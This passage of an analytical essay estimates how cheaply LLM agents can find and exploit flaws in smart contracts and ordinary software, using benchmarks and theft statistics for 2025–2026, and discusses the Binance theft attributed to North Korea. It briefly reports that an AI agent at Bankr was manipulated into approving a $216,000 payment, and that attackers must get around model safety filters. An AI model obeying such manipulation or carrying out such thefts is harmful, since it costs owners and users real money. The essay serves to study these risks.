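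Both models found the same two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5, the cheaper model, on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. That is $1,738 per flaw found. The average flaw brought in $1,847, leaving a profit of $109 per flaw.

In the break-even formula, *c* is $1.22 and *r* is 2 in 2,849, so *c/r* is $1,738. That would be the break-even value if the thief had no other costs. Spending $109 per theft on cash-out, or losing 6% of the takings to a launderer, would eliminate the profit. Two successes are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and a 95% confidence interval for the attack cost per theft runs from about $500 to $14,000.

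The sweep made $218 in total from six months' worth of new tokens. In late 2025, an agent's attacks could bring in enough to cover its computing costs, but hardly anyone would have left a legal job for that income.

A thief could probably have done better even then. Most of the spending went on contracts that yielded nothing, and Xiao and colleagues consider the cost a rough upper bound because a thief could skip the least promising ones. One of the two flaws was worth $2,500 in October but would have brought in nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available in that token.

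Attacks were also getting cheaper. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by 70%, mostly within six months. If every check in the sweep also became 70% cheaper and the success rate stayed the same, the attack cost per theft would drop from $1,738 to about $520.

### Richer contracts were not harder to rob

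Xiao and colleagues compared the amounts stolen from 48 contracts in 2025 with several measures of code complexity and found almost no correlation. The contract's age made little difference either. The amount stolen seemed to depend mainly on how much money the contract held at the time.

If *c* and *r* are the same for every contract, a thief should start with the richest. At the sweep's success rate, a $1.22 check would bring in about $700 on average from a contract holding $1 million, but only 70 cents from one holding $1,000, which is a loss. The thief could spend over 500 times $1.22 examining the richer contract and still profit on average. Cheaper checks therefore make it worthwhile to search large targets more thoroughly and to start searching small ones.

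But the success rate probably does differ. The 48 contracts had all been robbed, so they can't show how many rich contracts would have withstood an attack. Owners of large contracts can pay for more security reviews, and if these made success 1,000 times rarer on the $1 million contract, the two checks would bring in the same amount on average. Rich contracts are better targets only if the success rate falls by a smaller factor than the value rises.

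### Cheap models and expensive ones

Gervais and Zhou (2025) compared the costs of different models in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*. Their system, A1, lets an LLM read a contract's code and test attacks on a copy of the blockchain. In mid-2025 they ran six models twice on each of 36 contracts that thieves had already robbed. The last column of the table shows the cost per attempt divided by the success rate.

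| Model | Average cost per attempt | Attempts that succeeded | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | $3.59 | 54% | $6.62 |
| o3 | $0.35 | 43% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.56 | 25% | $2.24 |
| Qwen3 | $0.03 | 18% | $0.17 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.10 | 17% | $0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.03 | 15% | $0.20 |

Again, every contract had a flaw. If only one contract in 1,000 did, the attack cost per theft would be 1,000 times the figure in the last column, or about $6,600 for o3-pro and $170 for Qwen3. On these numbers, the weaker model, Qwen3, costs far less per theft.

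The ranking changes if each check has other costs, because a model that fails more often needs more checks per theft. Gervais and Zhou allow $3 per check for infrastructure in their profit estimates. Adding that to the average costs above makes o3 the cheapest, at about $7,800 per theft, compared with $12,200 for o3-pro and $16,700 for Qwen3.

Starting late also lowers the success rate. For 19 of the flaws, Gervais and Zhou worked out how long each had existed before the real theft, and simulated whether A1 would have finished first. Using o3-pro, A1 succeeded in time in 46.5% of cases if it started as soon as the flaw appeared, 27% after a day's delay, and 21% after a week's. Waiting a week therefore more than doubles the attack cost per theft. But thieves eventually found all of these flaws. A flaw in abandoned code that nobody else examines may last for years, so delay should matter less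 there.

The performance gap between cheap and expensive models was still small a year later. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repeating 200 past thefts and scored them by the average share of the original thief's profit they captured. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, scored 36.6% at 37 cents per case. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 43.7% at $2.39, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at $4.45. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost the most, at $14.92, and scored only 20.2%.

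These prices exclude the cost of finding the flaw, because the researchers told the agents which function contained it and what type it was. When the agents had to work this out themselves, DeepSeek was right in 22.6% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 37.5%. The cheap model was therefore further behind at finding flaws, which accounted for most of the spending in the 2025 sweep.

Huang and colleagues used special access programmes to test some of the commercial models with their safety filters switched off. A criminal would have to get around those filters or use a model without them. The price of a downloadable model like DeepSeek is therefore probably a better guide to what criminals pay.

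### Can agents rob unfamiliar contracts?

Past thefts make an easy test if the models' training data included accounts of them, and this led to a dispute in early 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presented a test, developed with the investment firm Paradigm, that used 117 flaws from 40 security reviews. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71% at exploiting flaws, while GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3%. Agents did worse at finding flaws, and EVMbench's creators concluded that this was the main obstacle.

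OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that reviews smart contracts, replied that many of the reviews were probably in the models' training data. It also checked some of the newer flaws and judged that at least four of them could not be exploited.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, avoided the training problem by using 22 thefts that took place after the release of every model they tested. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that could be graded. But when five agents tried to steal from all 22 contracts, with up to six hours for each, none of the 110 attempts made a profit. If *r* is zero, attacks lose money however little each attempt costs. The agents often lacked information about the other contracts that the target relied on, or stopped after several failures. Peng and colleagues concluded that exploiting a flaw was harder than it had appeared from EVMbench.

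Those agents used models from February 2026 or earlier, and a stronger model soon did much better. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, 2026) repeated Anthropic's test with 12 thefts reported since the start of the year. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts in simulation, taking $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million.

The two tests used different thefts, and the models in Anthropic's test had eight attempts at each contract, so the difference in results may partly reflect how the tests were designed. Still, the failures Peng and colleagues recorded are no longer a good guide to what attackers can do.

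Since late 2025, the amount that Anthropic's best models steal in simulated attacks has doubled about every three weeks. A few high-value contracts make up much of the total, so a model that learns to steal from one more of them can add millions of dollars without becoming any cheaper to run. The doubling therefore doesn't mean that the cost of an attack halves every three weeks.

### Attacks on ordinary software

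Outside cryptocurrency, a widely repeated comparison comes from a study by the security companies Wiz and Irregular. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (2026) reported that AI agents did work for under $50 that would typically cost close to $100,000 if people did it.

For Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans*, the companies built ten websites with flaws modelled on real break-ins and tested three models from 2025 on them. The agents solved nine of the ten, six for less than $1 per success and three for $1 to $10, including the cost of failed runs. The report gives no cost for human labour, but it lists the bug bounties for eight of the original flaws, which add up to $92,300. If the $100,000 comes from these bounties, it measures what companies paid to learn of the flaws, which can be far more than the cost of finding them.

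The low AI costs also depended on telling the agents where to look. When the agents had to search all the sites at once, they solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The figures leave out the cost of building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying someone to supervise it. Even ten times the cost would be small compared with a typical ransomware payment.

Harder targets cost more. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) tested two downloadable Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, on ExploitGym, a set of known flaws in browsers, the Linux operating system and other widely used programs. It ran the models in teams of agents and compared their results with published results for OpenAI's models. The last column is again a simple division.

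| Model | Average cost per flaw attempted | Flaws exploited | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $147 | 293 of 869 | $436 |
| GPT-5.5 | $35.43 | 129 of 869 | $239 |
| GLM-5.3 | $20.91 | 157 of 485 | $65 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.80 | 79 of 225 | $14 |

The comparison favours the GLM models because Wang and colleagues chose which flaws to try them on. Counting every skipped flaw as a failure raises the models' costs to $116 and $53 per success, still well below GPT-5.5's cost.

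GPT-5.6 Sol exploited more than twice as many flaws as GPT-5.5, but the extra 164 cost almost $600 each. Attacks that older models could already carry out are getting cheaper, while the newest models make harder attacks possible at a higher price. Attackers who target poorly protected small firms would gain mostly from the cheap models, while those who want to break into a rich, well-defended company might be willing to pay for the expensive ones.

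All four models began with a flaw that someone else had found. The cost of finding flaws is less certain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. The companies using it reported far more flaws than before, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, so they may simply have searched more. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data.

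Skilled time may be getting cheaper along with computing. In an earlier study by the research organisation RAND, people with AI assistance mostly struggled with a set of hacking challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents available in April 2026 on the same challenges, and the agents solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. If that carries over to real attacks, it would ease the shortage of skilled time that seems to have kept ransomware gangs focused on large victims.

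### Rivals, cash-out and defended systems

None of these prices includes the full cost of a theft. In the 2025 sweep, other people soon found both flaws that the agents had found. An anonymous outsider rescued the money from one contract and returned it to its owners. A thief used the other flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the agents found it.

Gervais and Zhou include such a rival in their estimate of the break-even value. They assume that a check costs $3, that one contract in 1,000 has a flaw and that an equally good rival has a 50% chance of finding it first. The attacker then breaks even on a contract worth $6,000, while a defender who earns only bug bounties needs one worth $60,000. If both sides missed 46% of flaws, as o3-pro did, the attacker's break-even value would rise to about $7,600.

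With one equal rival, the sweep would have lost money, because the average takings per flaw would have halved to about $920 while the cost stayed at $1,738. Better tools lower *c* for everyone, but they also bring more rivals to each flaw, which lowers *r*, so the cost of a check can fall much faster than the cost of a theft.

The smart-contract simulations also end once the agent has the money, so they leave out frozen coins, laundering fees and arrests. If cashing out cost $500 per theft, that would be less than a quarter of the break-even value at the sweep's prices, but about half if checks became 70% cheaper.

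The prices are probably more realistic for smart contracts than for company networks. A thief can rehearse on a private copy of a blockchain, as the researchers did, without alerting anyone, but a failed attempt on a company's network may set off an alarm. ExploitGym's standard test is also run with some common protections switched off. Wiz's websites gave the agents a clear signal when an attack had succeeded. Without that signal, the agents tended to report flaws that weren't real or exaggerate minor ones.

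Wiz also tried an agent on a real case, asking it to work out how an intruder had got into a company's server. The agent failed after about an hour because it kept to the few leads it had been given. A human investigator who searched more widely found the answer in about five minutes.

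## Smart-contract thefts in 2025 and 2026

Thefts from smart contracts multiplied in 2026 and the typical loss fell, as expected if attacks had become as cheap in practice as in simulation. But thefts above $2 million also became more common, which a shift to smaller targets can't explain, and part of the overall increase comes from organisations listing small thefts they used to leave out.

### Fewer thefts in 2025, many more in 2026

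In 2025 thieves took more money in fewer thefts. The security company SlowMist counted 200 incidents, down from 410 in 2024, while losses rose 46% to $2.9 billion, according to Unlock Blockchain (2025). The exchange Bybit lost almost $1.5 billion in a single theft. Without it, total losses would have fallen to about $1.5 billion, but the average theft would still have grown from $4.9 million to $7.4 million.

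The pattern reversed in 2026. Immunefi, which runs bug bounties for cryptocurrency projects, compared thefts from January to November in 2025 and 2026, using a public list kept by DefiLlama, a website that collects data on decentralised finance. Incidents rose from 134 to 377, and the median loss fell from about $811,000 to about $400,000. Smart-contract flaws accounted for about half of the incidents in 2026 but only 5% of the losses.

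That 5% is low mainly because of one theft of $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance in October, which did not involve a smart contract. DefiLlama's *Crypto Hacks* (2026) puts losses for the year at $8.86 billion by early December. Without the Binance theft, smart-contract flaws would account for just under a fifth of losses. Excluding it hardly changes the median.

The thefts varied widely in size. DefiLlama lists 49 incidents for November and gives amounts for 40 of them, totaling about $107 million. The Brazilian exchange Mercado Bitcoin lost $40 million of that. The nine thefts below $100,000 totaled about $330,000, or 0.3% of the month's losses. Small thefts made up a similarly small share of losses in the invented population of targets used earlier.

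### What each tracker counts

Organisations that track thefts agree much more closely on the amount stolen than on the number of incidents, because they all record a theft of $100 million but differ on whether to list one of $20,000. For the third quarter of 2026, EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) cites one count of 268 incidents with losses of $1.28 billion and another of 107 incidents with losses of $1.18 billion.

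Four companies published figures for the first half of 2026. TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency payments, published *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026), and CertiK, which reviews smart contracts, published *Hack3D* (2026). *Crypto Hacks H1 2026* (Sypalo and Syrotin, 2026) gives the figures of Global Ledger, another tracing company. Unchained (2026) reports that the security company Blockaid found 3.4 times as many incidents in those six months as in all of 2025, which implies about 62 incidents in 2025.

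| Tracker | Incidents, first half of 2025 | Incidents, first half of 2026 | Losses, first half of 2026 | Smart-contract exploits, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | 83 | 207 | $972 million | 125 |
| Sypalo and Syrotin | 119 | 224 | $1.32 billion | 150 |
| Blockaid | about 62 (whole year) | 212 | $1.1 billion | – |
| CertiK | 345 | 344 | $1.32 billion | 204 |
| CertiK, without phishing | 213 | 281 | $949 million | 204 |

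CertiK found almost no change in the total because it also counts phishing, which fell from 132 incidents to 63. All other incidents rose by 32%. That is still far less than the 149% increase TRM Labs found, most likely because CertiK was already counting small thefts. CertiK's *Hack3D Q2+H1 Report* (2024) gives a median loss of only $204,614 for the second quarter of 2024, compared with Immunefi's median of $2.2 million for 2024 and 2025 together.

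CertiK recorded more incidents in the second quarter of 2024 (184) than in an average quarter of the first half of 2026 (172). Without phishing, the quarterly figure rose from 117 to about 140. SlowMist's figures also suggest that 2025 was unusually quiet, so any comparison with that year exaggerates the longer-term increase.

Some trackers seem to share data, so their agreement is little evidence that their figures are accurate. According to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026), Immunefi reported 207 incidents and $972 million in losses for the first half of 2026. TRM Labs reported the same numbers. Immunefi also warns in *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* that adding up its losses by blockchain overstates the total, because it counts a theft once for each blockchain it affects.

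Trackers also disagree about what counts as a smart-contract exploit. Sypalo and Syrotin attribute $529 million of losses to such exploits, while CertiK attributes $152 million. In April, thieves took almost $300 million each from two services, Kelp DAO and Drift. Sypalo and Syrotin's total probably includes one of those thefts, since the losses they attribute to stolen keys and phishing are too small to include both. CertiK's total is too small to include either. DefiLlama classifies the theft from Mercado Bitcoin as a case of flawed program logic, although the thieves broke into the exchange's own systems. Immunefi's estimate that smart-contract flaws caused half of the incidents is therefore approximate.

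### How many more thefts should smaller targets bring?

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the number of targets worth more than *v* is often roughly proportional to *v*^(−α), where α is the tail exponent. A low α means that a few targets hold most of the money and that attackers who start going after smaller targets gain relatively few new targets.

The largest and the median theft give a rough estimate of α. Among *N* thefts, one is as big as the largest and *N*/2 are at least as big as the median. If the formula holds, then

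*N/2 = (largest ÷ median)^α*

TRM Labs recorded 207 thefts, with a median loss of $219,000 and a largest loss of $292 million. The largest was about 1,330 times the median, which gives an α of 0.65. CertiK's figures give 0.67. For DefiLlama's 377 incidents, α is 0.54 with the Binance theft and 0.76 without it. A value near 0.6 is a reasonable middle. It also happens to match the invented population, which had four times as many targets for every tenfold fall in value.

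With this kind of distribution, the median theft is a fixed multiple of the break-even value, so a halved median implies a halved break-even value. That should multiply the number of thefts by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, but the actual count rose 2.8-fold. If smaller targets alone explained that increase, the break-even value would have fallen by a factor of 5.6, and the median would have dropped to about $145,000 instead of $400,000. Something else must have nearly doubled the count. There may have been more attackers, the same attackers may have made more attempts, or DefiLlama may have counted more widely.

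This calculation is very crude. It estimates the shape of the whole distribution from two thefts, one of them the least typical of all, and assumes that robbed targets resemble the targets that thieves could have robbed. It also assumes a minimum below which nobody steals. With α at 0.6 and a median of $400,000, that minimum would be about $126,000, but nine of the 40 November thefts with known amounts were below $100,000. Still, the conclusion that smaller targets aren't the whole explanation doesn't depend much on α, because using 0.54 or 0.76 instead of 0.6 changes the expected increase only to between 1.5 and 1.7.

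A threshold of $126,000 is also far above the $1,738 per flaw that Xiao and colleagues spent on their sweep in late 2025. If thieves had robbed every target worth more than $1,738, the median theft would have been about $5,500. Thefts of a few thousand dollars rarely appear on any list. Either thieves still had enough richer targets to occupy them, or they stole such sums and nobody reported the thefts.

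Thieves also keep less than the listed amounts. In November someone stole tokens worth $496,000 from users of the LUKSO network but received only about $95,000 after exchanging them for ether, Ethereum's currency, according to DefiLlama. A theft from the token project TENDRIL is listed at $550,000, but one estimate puts the attacker's profit at no more than $181,910. The share the thief kept, *m* in the break-even formula, was about 0.2 in the first case and at most 0.33 in the second. Keeping a fifth of the takings would raise a break-even value of $1,738 to about $8,700, still a small fraction of the median theft.

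### Did the lists simply get longer?

DefiLlama now counts even very small thefts, such as one of 70 cents in October from a project called Coffer. It has also added older thefts to its list. A June 2026 summary from oanor's *Crypto Hacks API*, which resells access to DefiLlama's data, showed 97 incidents for all of 2025. By December, DefiLlama listed 134 for the first eleven months of 2025 alone. The number of incidents from before 2026 rose from 448 in the June copy to 1,008 in the December list, though the June copy may have been incomplete.

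In March 2026, Immunefi had reported the same 97 incidents for 2025, and 94 for 2024, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks average $25 million as largest exploits skew industry losses* (2026). Comparing 377 with 97 would give nearly a fourfold increase. Comparing it with 134 is fairer but may still overstate the increase, because a theft of $20,000 is easier to record the day after it happens than a year later.

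Late additions can also hide an increase. Bitpush (2025) reported that TRM Labs had counted 75 hacks in the first half of 2025, and the company later raised that count to 83. If it raises its 2026 count by a similar proportion, the difference between the two years will stay about the same.

Counting only large thefts avoids most of this problem, since few trackers would have missed a theft of several million dollars. The median of the 191 thefts Immunefi recorded in 2024 and 2025 was $2.2 million, so about four a month were larger than that. DefiLlama's entries for three periods in the second half of 2026 allow a comparison.

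| Period in 2026 | Thefts above $2.2 million | Of these, through flaws in code or voting rules |
|---|---|---|
| 6–27 August | 6 | 6 |
| 8–31 October | 7 | 2 |
| November | 9 | 3 |

The total is 22 thefts in 76 days, or almost nine a month. Large thefts seem to have become about twice as common, which is close to the increase that smaller targets did not explain. Thefts through flaws in code or voting rules alone came to more than four a month, matching the monthly rate for thefts of all kinds in 2024 and 2025.

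These three periods may have been worse than the rest of the year, and the last column relies partly on brief descriptions of thefts that were still under investigation. But wider counting of small thefts can't explain the increase in large ones. That increase fits better with skilled time becoming less scarce, which should lead to more thefts from rich targets too. An increase in the number of rich targets would have the same effect. TRM Labs attributes the rising count to thousands of new services, tokens and contracts, but doesn't say how quickly the number holding large sums is growing.

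### Coin prices, defenders and an older decline

Falling coin prices may partly explain the lower median. The Truebit theft in January 2026 implies an ether price of about $3,100, and the LUKSO theft in November implies about $1,900, a fall of 39%. Dollar-linked tokens keep their value, so falling prices should have lowered the median by less than that. They also don't seem to explain the timing well. The median theft on DefiLlama's list in November was about $517,000, higher than the figure for the year so far, although ether was much cheaper than in January. Lower prices should also have made fewer targets worth attacking, not more.

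The typical theft was shrinking long before AI agents could steal from smart contracts. The Block's *Immunefi says DeFi is 'getting safer' as exploit losses fall 74%* reports that the median loss in decentralised finance fell from $6 million in 2022 to $1.5 million in 2025, or about 37% a year. At that rate, DefiLlama's median would have fallen from $811,000 in 2025 to about $510,000 in 2026 without AI. Only the further drop to $400,000 would need a new explanation. The comparison is rough because the two medians cover different sets of thefts, but it removes much of the evidence for the smaller-target prediction.

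Immunefi credits the long decline to defensive work, including continuous monitoring and research paid for through its bounties. It has an interest in that explanation, but defences clearly reduced some thefts in 2026. In November an attacker withdrew $2.2 million from the trading service Arcus, and a limit on the speed of withdrawals blocked another $3 million. The theft was smaller because of the limit, so the attacker may not have been looking for a small target.

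Owners also learned of thefts sooner. Sypalo and Syrotin found that the average time before a theft became public fell from 37 hours in the first half of 2025 to 18 hours a year later, and the share of stolen money that owners recovered rose from 4.6% to 10.9%. They don't claim that faster reporting caused the higher recovery rate. Recovered money lowers the thief's share *m*, but an increase of 6.3 percentage points is too small to offset a large fall in attack costs.

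The trackers even disagree about whether defences improved in 2025. Immunefi's figures show losses in decentralised finance rising from $534 million to $680 million that year, while SlowMist's show them falling from $1.03 billion to $649 million.

### Do thieves prefer old code?

Researchers have no list of which contracts have guardians, so they use the age of the code as a proxy to test the prediction about unwatched targets. CertiK counted 73 contracts at least a year old that were exploited in the first half of 2026, compared with 45 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be more than triple the 2025 total. CertiK interprets the growing share of old contracts as a sign that attackers are systematically going back over old code.

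The number of old contracts grows every year, but not that fast. If developers had published the same number of contracts each year since 2020, the number at least a year old would have grown by only about a fifth between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Either thieves became more interested in old contracts, or thefts of all kinds became more common and CertiK recorded more of them.

Testing the prediction requires knowing how many old and new contracts hold money. The 73 old contracts correspond to about 36% of CertiK's 204 code exploits. If 80% of the contracts that hold money are old, a new contract was about seven times as likely to be robbed as an old one. If only 20% are old, an old contract was about twice as likely to be robbed as a new one. None of the trackers gives that percentage, so the share of old contracts among the victims doesn't show whether age makes a contract a likelier target.

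A contract's age is also an imperfect sign of neglect. A popular lending service may run five-year-old code that hundreds of researchers have read, while only its developer may have read the code of a token published last week. A fair comparison of watched and unwatched contracts would have to account for flaws that thieves or researchers had already found, because an old contract that still holds money has survived earlier searches.

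The *Monthly Report* (2026) from Nominis, another company that monitors cryptocurrency crime, concludes that attackers prefer poorly monitored money and treat dormant contracts as dependable, easy targets. It bases this conclusion on contracts that thieves had robbed, so dormant contracts that thieves left alone would not appear in its data.

A case outside smart contracts offers cleaner evidence. On 1 November thieves exploited a flaw in BTCPay Server, a program for accepting cryptocurrency payments, to steal from merchants who ran their own copies. The developers had fixed the flaw in August, so merchants who had installed the update were safe from it. According to DefiLlama, merchants who kept their spending keys on another device were also unaffected. All of these merchants used the same program, and the thefts hit those who had taken neither precaution.

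Compiled code once deterred thieves from attacking unverified contracts, but LLMs can now work through it quickly. Chainalysis found that thieves had taken at least $36.7 million from services with unverified contracts over six months, according to BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*.

The $36.7 million doesn't show whether hiding the code became more dangerous. That would also require knowing how much thieves took from such contracts in earlier years and how much the contracts held. If Chainalysis's six months include January 2026, the Truebit theft alone made up about 70% of the total.

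### Truebit

Truebit is a company that performs demanding computations for other cryptocurrency projects. One of its smart contracts sold the company's token, TRU, for ether and bought it back at a price set by a formula. The contract was five years old and unverified, according to Halborn, which reviews smart contracts. For an extremely large order, the calculation produced a number too big for the program to store, so the price came out close to zero. In January 2026 an attacker bought TRU for almost nothing and sold it back to the contract. The Record reported that security companies traced 8,535 ether, worth $26.4 million, to the attacker.

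Programmers had known about this kind of error for years, and DL News notes that developers now check new contracts for it rigorously. Nobody had checked the old contract for it, or at least nobody had acted on what they found.

The theft supports the unwatched-target prediction but gives little support to the smaller-target one, because even an expensive manual search would have been profitable. If a specialist spent $100,000 studying each such contract and succeeded once in 100 tries, the attack cost would be $10 million per theft, well below $26 million. Truebit had probably stayed safe because few people had the skill to read compiled code, and those people had other things to do or did not think of looking there. The expense of an attack was probably not what protected it. AI could therefore remove Truebit's kind of protection without making small targets worth robbing.

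Truebit did have guardians of a sort, outsiders who watch for suspicious payments. The theft became public within 16 minutes, the fastest disclosure Sypalo and Syrotin recorded in the half-year, and the company responded about two hours later. But nobody could reverse the payments by then, which is why an outsider who watches payments is a much weaker guardian than one who reads the code beforehand.

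Twelve days earlier, the attacker's wallet had taken money from another project, Sparkle, and researchers traced the wallet's funding back to November, according to Rekt's *Truebit*. The attacker was therefore not an opportunist who stumbled on a flaw. One offender can carry out several thefts, which is one reason the number of thefts is a poor measure of how many new offenders there are.

### How much of this was AI?

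No public evidence shows whether the Truebit attacker used AI. In DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars*, a specialist at Halborn called the case a likely candidate because an AI search would be good at finding a familiar type of error in an old contract. A patient human could have found it too. The specialist also argues that attackers can now profit from targets too small for defenders to justify the cost of equivalent checks, and the article says that some attackers will search for flaws worth only a few hundred dollars.

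Stephen Ajayi of Hacken, another security company, sees signs of AI in attackers' identical attempts on many contracts at once and in the speed at which they probe thousands. Ordinary scripts can do both, and booters and mass attacks on websites used them long before LLMs. The lending service Loopscale received more than 30,000 malicious requests a day in the autumn of 2026, which shows how cheap attempts have become but not what generated them. Loopscale said its depositors lost nothing, so none of those attempts would appear in a count of successful thefts from users.

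In one widely reported "AI exploit", the AI was the target. Someone manipulated an AI agent at a company called Bankr into approving a payment, in a theft that cost $216,000. Blockaid expects more such cases as companies give agents control over money, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026). These cases would raise the number of thefts even if nobody used AI to search for flaws.

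Opinions on the danger differ widely. Gerrit Hall, co-founder of the security company Firepan, told DL News that everyone should stop using decentralised finance because AI coding agents are improving so fast. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reported that TRM Labs believes the April attackers used AI to select targets and design their attacks. If so, looking for AI only in small thefts from old contracts will underestimate its role. Mitchell Amador, Immunefi's chief executive, is calmer and takes the long fall in losses as a sign that "the industry is learning." All three companies sell security services and can benefit commercially from either alarm or reassurance.

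The timing only weakly supports an AI explanation. TRM Labs recorded 84 thefts in the first quarter of 2026 and 123 in the second. DefiLlama's list averages about 33 incidents a month from January to October and has 49 in November. A rise like this would be expected if attackers gradually adopted better models, but more contracts and more thorough record-keeping could also produce it.

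## The Binance theft and North Korea's choice of targets

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The American government blames a North Korean state team with a long record of robbing exchanges. Thefts had multiplied in 2026 and the typical loss had fallen, which suggests a move towards small targets, but the Binance theft accounts for 72% of the year's losses on DefiLlama's list.

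### How the thieves reached the money

Binance published its account of the theft five days later. According to the summary in Greig (2026), *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, the attack began in June, when an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software instead. Binance's security staff noticed and replaced his computer, but the thieves had already learned about his job and his colleagues.

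They next targeted another engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews with a company that did not exist, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the thieves used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to misuse the service that authorises withdrawals.

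*Binance Hit by Record-Breaking $6.3bn Hack in Largest Crypto Heist* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Binance found no evidence that any private keys had leaked. The theft was an infrastructure compromise because the thieves could make Binance's own systems sign payments and so didn't need copies of the keys.

The first transfers came to almost $400 million. Binance's staff were already investigating when another $1.4 billion left in bitcoin, and about 50 more transactions brought the total above $6 billion. Most of the money left in about 20 minutes, across ten blockchains. Binance said it lost time because it had to work out how to revoke the thieves' access during the theft.

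Binance says it stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026, so its guardians usually succeeded. The size of the prize seems to have outweighed the low odds of success, which fits rational-choice theory better than routine-activity theory. A defender of routine-activity theory could reply that a guardian who failed was not capable, but judging guardians by the outcome makes the theory hard to test.

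### The evidence against North Korea

The cryptocurrency-tracing companies TRM Labs, Elliptic and Chainalysis attributed the theft to a North Korean team known as TraderTraitor. The FBI did the same two days after the theft. North Korea denied any role and called the accusation "absurd".

The companies rely largely on habits visible in the public payment record. *It's always North Korea* (White, 2026) explains that North Korean thieves tend to fund their wallets, make test payments and launder money in recognisable ways. Elliptic also linked one of the wallets that received Binance's money to an earlier theft from the exchange Bitget. Another group could imitate TraderTraitor's habits, but it would have little reason to send stolen money to a wallet that TraderTraitor controls.

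The three companies' agreement is weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be, because they study the same payments and earlier cases. If they were wrong to blame North Korea for Bitget, relying on the shared wallet would lead them to repeat the mistake. Still, the fake job interview matches dozens of earlier attacks that investigators have attributed to North Korea, and that evidence doesn't come from the payment record.

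### A few thefts hold most of the money

The Binance theft was more than four times as large as the previous record, which TraderTraitor had also set. OODA Loop's *The Largest Theft in History* reports that the group took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, apparently by using malware to trick the exchange into approving the transfers. Elliptic thought this was almost certainly the largest theft of any kind up to then, ahead of the $1 billion that Saddam Hussein took from Iraq's central bank in 2003.

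In April 2026, the trading service Drift and Kelp DAO each lost almost $300 million to thieves linked to North Korea. Bitget lost $388 million the same year. These three thefts and the Binance theft add up to about $7.3 billion, or 83% of DefiLlama's total for the year.

Thefts by all offenders through compromised keys and infrastructure also totaled about $7.3 billion in 2026, nearly all of it from Binance. The two totals may not cover the same thefts, since at least one tracker seems to count either Drift or Kelp DAO as a smart-contract exploit. Without Binance, such thefts would account for a little under $1 billion of the remaining $2.5 billion, a large but no longer overwhelming share.

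North Korea's share of the money stolen appears to be rising. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* attributes 79 of the 656 incidents recorded in 2025 (12%) to North Korea, but about 60% of the value stolen. TRM Labs put its share of the value at 76% for the first four months of 2026, and Chainalysis put it at 89% for the year by early November, after the Binance theft. These figures come from different organisations and each depends largely on one or two thefts, so they don't show a steady trend.

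The dollar estimates vary even for a single year. Elliptic's total for 2025 was over $2 billion, nearly three times its 2024 figure, according to cryptonewz (2025). That implies about $700 million for 2024, whereas a post on Binance's website gives $1.34 billion, apparently for the same year.

Even without Bybit, North Korean thefts in 2025 were larger than others. The remaining 78 averaged about $7 million, compared with $2.3 million for the 577 incidents not attributed to North Korea. But investigators examine a billion-dollar theft far more closely than a $20,000 one. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* mentions hundreds of smaller thefts from individuals, company founders and small projects that most counts omit. North Korean hackers therefore also rob small targets, and the records probably exaggerate their preference for large ones.

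North Korea's share of stolen cryptocurrency grew because it took much more, while everyone else apparently took about as much as before. Other thieves took about $1.3 billion in 2025, and the losses outside the four big thefts of 2026 come to about $1.5 billion. Eric Jardine, head of research at Chainalysis, says in *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026) that the North Koreans are "essentially crowding out other threat actors", but these totals don't show that.

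### Why the largest prizes suit a state team

In the break-even formula, the expected punishment *qF* is close to zero for North Korea's hackers because their government protects them. United Nations sanctions also leave the government few legal ways to earn as much foreign money as it can through theft. UN experts said in 2024 that cyber theft and other illicit finance could pay for about 40% of North Korea's weapons of mass destruction programmes, according to EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026). In Ehrlich's model, poor legal alternatives make crime more attractive, and the same applies here, except that the state makes the choice for its hackers.

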